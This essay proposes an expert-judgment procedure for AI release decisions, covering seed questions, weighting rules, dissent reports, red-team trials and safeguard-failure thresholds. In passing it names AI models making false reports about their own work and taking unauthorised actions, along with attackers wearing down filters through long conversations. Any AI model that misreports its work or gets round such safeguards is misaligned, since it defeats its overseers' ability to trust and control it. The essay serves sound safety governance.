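The workshop did not settle how to validate a model of catastrophic risk. The usual method is to compare predictions with outcomes, but these outcomes have not happened, and the estimates are meant to help prevent them. Jackson and colleagues discuss several partial checks.

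The easiest check is to vary each input and see how much the result changes. If doubling the time that criminals need for one step hardly affects the yearly damage, an error in that estimate matters little. If a small change in the number of criminal groups reverses the conclusion, the organiser knows to work on that estimate next. This check shows which errors would matter, but not whether the estimates contain them.

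Another approach is to compare several risk models with different structures. Workshop participants thought that two models could produce different damage estimates and still be useful if they ranked the possible countermeasures in the same order. That is true for a company deciding which defence to buy, but a release decision usually depends on whether the risk exceeds some limit, so the amount matters. If one model estimates the damage at $50 million and another at $500 million, both may rank the same countermeasure first, but only the second estimate exceeds a limit of $100 million.

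Incomplete coverage creates a similar problem. A set of scenarios includes only the attacks that somebody thought of and had time to model, so several participants regarded the total estimated risk as a lower bound. A total above the limit gives the developer a strong reason not to release the model, but the true risk may exceed the limit even when the total is below it.

The most convincing check is to test one part of the estimate directly. The organiser can record the panel's prediction for a task before running a trial in which novices attempt it with and without an AI model. The earlier question about 100 graduates and a test network could be tested this way. The trial can show whether the experts overestimate or underestimate how much the model helps someone who attempts the task, but it cannot establish how many criminals will try.

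### Seed questions from AI research

Seed questions are easier to find in AI than in fields such as earthquake risk, because AI research produces answers quickly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, solved about 20% of the Cybench puzzles, and by that autumn Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved about 60%. An expert who predicted the autumn figure in February would have known the result within the year.

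The objection to testing language models on benchmark scores also applies to people, since an expert may follow AI progress closely and know little about crime. Seed questions would be better if they matched the parts of the estimate. Questions about benchmark results could test knowledge of AI, and the unpublished trials suggested earlier could test judgments about uplift. A developer's records could supply questions about misuse, such as how many accounts it closed for attempted hacking last quarter. These may be the most valuable, since the panels disagreed most about counts. The records include only misuse the developer detected, so the questions should be about the number of closed accounts, which someone can check, rather than the number of criminals.

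Existing forecasting contests do not yet fill this gap. Jackson and colleagues note that ForecastBench, which compares the forecasts of people and AI systems, has not covered the technical questions that matter most for AI risk. They suggest adapting such efforts for this purpose.

*Scalable Delphi* also came close to testing simulated experts with seed questions. Lorenz and Fritz used language models to repeat a 2019 study of melting ice sheets, which had applied the classical model to 22 experts, but they combined both the human and simulated answers with equal weights. For 2050 under strong warming, both simulated panels gave estimates of about 65 millimetres of sea-level rise, roughly half the human median of 120. Scoring the human and simulated panels on the same seed questions might have helped to show which deserved more trust, provided that the language models had not learned the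 answers in training. Questions about unpublished AI results would avoid that problem.

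## A sign-off procedure built from these methods

Researchers have tested most parts of structured expert judgment separately, but no published study appears to have tested them together on a release decision. A company that wants to combine them has to rely on inference where evidence is missing. Suppose such a company plans to release a new model to the public on 1 March 2027 and starts the procedure six weeks earlier.

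### The event and the limit

The organiser first defines the outcome that the company most wants to avoid. A "serious safeguard failure" could mean that, within 90 days of release, somebody gets the model to complete at least 10 of the 20 prohibited tasks on a sealed list, and the company takes more than 48 hours to block the method. Anyone with the list could check whether this had happened. The definition is an imperfect measure of harm, because such a failure might hurt nobody, and a criminal might be able to cause harm with only one of the tasks.

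The board then sets a limit, say a 3% chance of such a failure. Kasirzadeh (2024) objects in *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks* that developers' numerical thresholds lack rigorous justification, and this limit has the same problem, since no calculation leads to 3% rather than 1% or 5%. Murray and colleagues point out that U.S. aviation regulators require catastrophic failure conditions to occur less than once per billion flight hours. Aircraft engineers can calculate such a figure from measured failure rates of components, but an AI company has no comparable record. Its board should therefore write down its reasons for the limit before it sees any estimates.

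### Five dimensions with a minimum on each

The company also fixes the dimensions and a minimum for each. The figures here are only examples:

| Dimension | What the assessors judge | Minimum for release |
|---|---|---|
| Help with hacking | Extra break-ins per 100 graduates, with filters on | No more than 5 |
| Help with biological weapons | Extra novices per 100 who complete a harmless stand-in task, with filters on | No more than 2 |
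| Safeguards | Share of new attacks that get past the filters | No more than 1% |
| Honesty and obedience | False reports about its own work, and actions nobody authorised | No worse than the current model |
| Detection and response | Time taken to notice and block a staged misuse campaign | No more than 48 hours |

If the company has run the relevant trial, the assessors judge how far to trust the result; otherwise, they estimate what the result would be. Three assessors rate each dimension without seeing one another's ratings, and the majority decides whether the model meets the minimum. Eight people can cover all five dimensions if each rates at most two.

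The company can check the list for gaps against a published catalogue of risks. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Delphi study of 272 experts, used one that condenses 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks into 24 types. For each type missing from the company's list, an outsider could write a sentence on why it does not matter for this release.

### The order of work

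The remaining steps follow a fixed order, and the evidence for them is uneven:

| Step | Evidence | What is still inference |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Fix the questions, minimums and combination rule | Experts misread loosely worded questions in both a company survey and a panel | That these five dimensions cover the main risks |
| 2. Have separate assessors rate each dimension | Structured job interviews predict better than unstructured ones | That separation helps with AI models too |
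| 3. Ask seed questions | Performance weighting led on held-back questions in 26 of 33 studies | That skill on quick AI questions carries over to rare failures |
| 4. Collect private estimates with reasons | Delphi panels beat ordinary meetings in five of eight comparisons | That privacy helps colleagues who already know one another's views |
| 5. Hold one discussion | Mixed: in a RAND experiment it helped about as often as it hurt | That specialists have more to tell each other than students do |
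| 6. Revise privately | In most workshops, the average after discussion matched or beat the best-regarded member | That revision improves very small probabilities |
| 7. Make the overall call last | Final ratings by army interviewers and clinicians were about as accurate as totals | That a committee judging a single model does as well |
| 8. Record written dissent | Engineers recommend it, but the case rests on practice and not on experiments | That managers act on it |

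For the overall call, the sign-off group sees the ratings, both rounds of estimates and the reasons. It can refuse a model that has passed everything, or attach conditions, such as a first month with 500 vetted customers. It cannot approve a model that has failed a minimum or exceeded the 3% limit, though assessors can rate the model again if new evidence appears. Letting the group make the outcome stricter but never looser is a choice about values. A company that expected its model to speed up medical research might reasonably count delay as a harm and also let the group approve a model that had failed a minimum or exceeded the limit.

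### Seed questions with answers in weeks

The assessors answer about a dozen seed questions alongside the real ones. Most should concern evaluations that nobody has run yet, or failures that later testing will reveal:

| Seed question | When the answer arrives | Resemblance to a serious safeguard failure |
|---|---|---|
| How many of the 40 Cybench hacking puzzles will the model solve in next week's run? | Within days | Weak, since it concerns ability and not safeguards |
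| Of 500 attacks that an outside team will write next week, how many will get past the filters? | One or two weeks | Fairly close, but the attackers are paid testers |
| How many hours will the team need to find a method that works on 10 of 20 practice tasks? | Two weeks | Close, but far fewer people are trying |
| How many kinds of failure that the tests missed will staff find in three weeks of internal use? | Three weeks | Close in kind, but staff rarely set out to misuse the model |

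The last question has a precedent. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks revealed failures that the company's existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and built new evaluations from what it learned. An assessor who assumes that testing catches nearly everything would do badly on such a question, and the organiser would want to know that before relying on her estimate of the real risk.

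These questions all concern fairly common events, whereas the limit concerns a rare one. An assessor might guess correctly that about 12 of 500 attacks will succeed but be unable to tell a 1% risk from a 10% risk. The organiser can test this ability by asking about many events that are each unlikely. Suppose the filters currently block 60 known attacks. Before the next software update, each assessor gives the probability that each attack will work again afterwards.

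If an assessor gives every attack a 3% chance of working again and is right, five or more will work again only about 3% of the time, compared with about 73% if the true rate is 10%. A single update would therefore usually expose an assessor who was far too optimistic. But one programming mistake could disable many blocks at once, so the organiser should spread the questions over several updates or filters.

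People who run the evaluations must not share early results with the assessors. This matters most when some assessors are employees, because an employee who hears a result in casual conversation with a colleague could score highly without good judgment.

### Three assessors and a 3% limit

To keep the arithmetic short, suppose only three assessors estimate the chance of a serious safeguard failure. After discussion, their private answers are 0.5%, 2% and 15%. Their scores on the seed questions give them weights of 0.60, 0.35 and 0.05.

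| Combination rule | Calculation | Result | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | (0.5 + 2 + 15) / 3 | 5.8% | Refuse |
| Performance weights | 0.60 × 0.5 + 0.35 × 2 + 0.05 × 15 | 1.75% | Approve |
| Median | Middle answer | 2% | Approve |

The rules differ in how much the third assessor's estimate affects the result. With equal weights, an estimate above 9% from any one of the three assessors puts the average over the limit even if the other two say zero, so each effectively has a veto. With the median, the third assessor has no influence, and the result would still be 2% if she had said 90%.

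With performance weights, the decision depends on how much weight she gets. If the other two keep the same weights relative to each other, the average exceeds 3% once her weight is above about 14%. A dozen seed questions are too few to reliably distinguish a weight of 5% from one of 14%, because one or two narrow misses can change a weight by more than that difference.

A company that chooses a rule after seeing the estimates can therefore choose its decision, and can make a respectable argument for whichever rule it picks. It should fix the rule before anyone answers and also report the results under the other rules. Equal weighting is probably the better deciding rule here, because most of the seed questions concern common events and because one assessor's high estimate still affects the average. But an assessor who wants to stop the release can simply answer 50%, so a single high estimate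 should lead to a test before the company makes a final decision.

### What one alarmed assessor triggers

The company could set the trigger at 9%, three times the limit. When an assessor's final estimate reaches that level, she describes the failure she expects, and every assessor writes down what finding would raise or lower her estimate. An outside team then has ten working days to look for that failure.

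Suppose that she thinks there is a 15% chance that very long conversations wear down the filters, and that users will find the weakness if it exists. The team would find an existing weakness of this kind 80% of the time. If it finds nothing, her probability should fall to

(0.15 × 0.2) / (0.15 × 0.2 + 0.85) ≈ 3.4%

which brings the equal-weighted average down to 2.0%, below the limit. If the team does find the weakness, the company fixes it and repeats the tests. A poor test changes much less. If the team would find the weakness only 30% of the time, her estimate falls to 11% and the average to 4.5%, so the company still cannot release the model. The company can measure how good the team is by planting a few known weaknesses and counting how many it finds.

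Some alarms will be false. If each assessor has a 5% chance of raising an alarm about a sound model, a panel of three will delay 14% of sound releases and a panel of eight will delay 34%. A larger panel may therefore need a higher threshold for delaying a release. If the rule cancelled releases instead of delaying them, a false alarm would do much more harm, and assessors would hesitate to raise an alarm at all.

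### Written dissent and vetoes

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. According to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, the company wants someone from another team to look for weaknesses in that documentation and write a dissent report with an independent view of the risk, to which the training team must respond. Senior reviewers, including a research head or vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, then examine the case, and any one of them can stop the run. A company could use the same kind of dissent report for a release.

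An assigned critic ensures that someone looks for flaws even when everyone is satisfied. But she may not believe her own objections and could write a token report. Any assessor who still disagrees after the overall call should therefore write a one-page dissent stating what failure she expects, by when, and what would change her mind. The sign-off group replies in writing before the release. Because the prediction has a date, the company can later check who was right.

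Employees outside the panel should also be able to file a dissent. Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules*, which relies on an Axios report, describes staff at Anthropic and OpenAI raising concerns that their most advanced internal models could become too capable to release safely. The sign-off group may never learn what such employees know if they have no formal way to reach it.

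Safety engineers have a similar practice. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) recommends recording "defeaters", the doubts that would undermine a safety argument, and how the engineers dealt with each one. They then use this record when judging how much confidence the argument deserves.

Mowshowitz wants vetoes at more levels than OpenAI provides, including the board and the technical staff, so that the power to block a release does not rest with one layer of management. This would stop more bad releases if the veto holders judged independently. But a company may pick more compliant people for a post once it carries a veto, and a persuasive sceptic without a veto can do more good than a veto holder who never notices a problem. Written dissent gives the company less reason to keep sceptics out, because a dissenter cannot block a release alone.

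### Why outcomes test the panel slowly

Suppose the company signs off twenty models and none has a serious safeguard failure. If the true risk was 1% per model, the chance of a clean record is 0.99^20, or 82%. If it was 5%, the chance is 0.95^20, or 36%. A clean record is therefore only 2.3 times as likely at the lower risk. Someone who first thought the two risks equally likely should now be about 70% sure of the lower one.

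Even if each release carried a 14% risk, twenty in a row would be clean about one time in twenty. To rule out a 3% risk by the usual statistical standard, the company would need 99 clean releases in a row, or more than eight years of monthly releases. By then the models, safeguards and attackers would have changed so much that the early releases would be poor evidence of the latest one's risk.

One failure in twenty releases would not show whether the risk is 1% or 5% either. The probability of exactly one failure is 17% if the risk is 1% and 38% if it is 5%, which favours the higher risk by the same factor of about 2.3. Managers should not treat a clean record as proof that the panel works, or dismiss the panel after one bad result. Asking a dozen seed questions per release would give them 240 answers to judge the panel by over the same twenty releases.

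### Ways the procedure can fail

A company could follow every step and still get the answer it wanted. Four kinds of failure leave signs that an outsider could look for:

| Failure | Visible sign | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure from a launch date | The company announces a date before the assessors answer, or a ten-day test shrinks to three days | Record every change to the timetable and who asked for it |
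| The developer chooses the assessors | The same people return each time, except those who objected | Draw assessors at random from an independent pool |
| Someone filters the evidence | Assessors get summaries, and their requests for data go unanswered | Log each request and each refusal |
| Only dissenters get a follow-up | After the interviews, estimates move in one direction only | Put the same questions to everyone |

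AI companies are under considerable commercial pressure. Anthropic and OpenAI are both heading for potentially record-breaking stock market flotations, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), though OpenAI has delayed its flotation beyond this year while it works on safety. Pressure can also shift the burden of proof. In Fortune (2025), Miles Brundage, a former policy lead at OpenAI, accused the company of treating concerns as alarmist and demanding "overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers" before it would act. A fixed limit puts the burden of proof on the company, which may release the model only if the estimates are low enough.

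Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe argued that an organisation should not provide services to a developer and later audit it. The paper lists random assignment of evaluators among its research priorities, but this helps only if the developer did not choose the pool of evaluators. Two new California laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, could provide a basis for an independent pool. They set up a framework for third-party evaluation and audits, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*.

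Filtered evidence is harder to detect. In a post on external testing, OpenAI describes a case where outside assessors reviewed its methods and evidence when running their own tests was less practical. OpenAI also has subject experts try out models directly and answer structured surveys. Assessors who review a company's evidence can catch a bad method and ask about gaps, but they may never learn of a test that the company left out. Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed embedded evaluators with offices, badges and company laptops, who would be more likely to find such a test.

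Anthropic's February 2026 survey is the clearest example of following up only with dissenters. A panel could make the opposite mistake by following up only with members who gave low estimates.

Written rules have limits. David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports for OpenAI's major launches, resigned and argued that the industry must look beyond specific rules to its culture. Mowshowitz, in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, agrees that people determined to game rules will find a way. For instance, an organiser who wanted a friendly panel could write seed questions that favour optimists. Publishing the questions and dates is still useful because outsiders can check them, whereas they cannot observe a lab's culture.

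### Proposals for safety cases

Researchers have proposed using expert elicitation to measure confidence in safety cases. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, examined part of an argument that a model would not pose an unacceptable hacking risk. They suggest estimating the probability of each lowest-level claim and then combining the probabilities. The part they examined had seven components. To be 95% confident in its conclusion, they needed to be 99.3% confident in each component, because

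0.993^7 ≈ 0.95

Few assessors can tell 98% from 99.3%, but if the true figure for each component were 98%, confidence in the conclusion would be only 87%. A complete safety case would be harder still, because with 30 components, each would need about 99.8%.

This calculation assumes that the argument needs every component and that the components are independent. Barrett and colleagues suggest that making several arguments for the same claim might ease the problem. If two independent arguments each have an 80% chance of being sound, there is a 96% chance that at least one is. In practice, both may rely on the same tests of the same model, in which case the second adds much less.

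Doubt about an argument is also different from the risk of a failure. Barrett and colleagues compare it to a weather forecaster who predicts sunshine and turns out to be wrong one time in twenty. If the safety argument is sound, the risk of a serious safeguard failure might be 1%. If it is unsound, the risk might be 20%. With 95% confidence in the argument, the overall risk is

0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 20% = 1.95%

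but if the risk under an unsound argument is 50%, the total is 3.45% and exceeds the limit. Assessors should therefore estimate how bad things would be if the argument failed, as well as how likely it is to fail.

Barrett and colleagues get the probabilities from a Delphi panel consisting only of language models, partly because outsiders can rerun it. But a repeatable number can still be wrong, as the gap between the two simulated ransomware panels showed. The paper's advice on human critics is more convincing. It recommends having people outside the company look explicitly for flaws, and prioritizing doubts by how likely each is to hold up, how much it would damage the case, and how much work it would take to resolve.

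Murray and colleagues' method follows the chain of events from an attacker to the damage, rather than the steps of an argument. It produces statements such as "a 10% chance of more than $1 billion in damage a year", which a board can compare with a limit. It also links risk estimates to test scores, so a company could reuse much of the experts' work for its next model. The two approaches can be combined, because a safety case can cite the risk estimate as evidence.

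Murray and colleagues accept that the difficulty of reaching high confidence applies partly to their own method, but believe that ranges and simulation still allow confident claims. This seems too optimistic, because a simulation calculates from the experts' ranges without checking them. If those ranges are too narrow, the resulting range will be too narrow as well.

### Time, cost and false precision

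The procedure would take each assessor about four days: two to read the evidence, one to answer some 20 questions, and one for discussion and revision. That is 32 person-days for eight assessors, plus several weeks of the organiser's time. A large AI company could easily afford this, but it might not have the time. OpenAI dropped GPT-6.1 Astra less than a month after it launched GPT-6 Astra, so a six-week procedure could not have kept up with its planned releases.

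A standing panel could save time by re-rating only the dimensions for which the evidence has changed. In Jackson and colleagues' workshop, participants generally wanted risk models to be updated when new evidence appears, not only on a fixed schedule. The company should list the triggers in advance, such as a newly discovered way past the filters or a large jump in a test score. Otherwise, managers in a hurry can decide that nothing important has changed.

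False precision is a more serious objection. Jackson and colleagues warn that a detailed model can give a false sense of accuracy when the evidence is thin. Murray and colleagues describe one alternative, sorting risks into broad bands that span orders of magnitude. Bands better reflect what assessors know, but assessors still have to give numbers when the limit is a number, because a band from 1% to 10% cannot show whether a risk is below a 3% limit.

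The way the organiser presents the estimates can reduce the danger. In *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024), some practitioners had used confidence assessments to decide on deployment, while others found the results too subjective or hard to interpret. Barrett and colleagues recommend showing executives pictures instead of text wherever possible. For example, a line with dots at 0.5%, 2% and 15% and a mark at 3% would make it obvious that the average of 5.8% matches nobody's estimate.

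Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, thinks that a mature understanding of AI risks and how to reduce them could easily take decades. He argues that companies should adopt imperfect practices early and keep improving them instead of waiting for better methods, and that critics should ask how often companies revise their frameworks and whether they resolve the open questions. A company can do this and still fix its rules in advance if it revises the procedure only between releases. After ten releases, it would have answers to about 120 seed questions and could check whether performance weights had done better than equal weights on questions that weren't used to set the performance weights.
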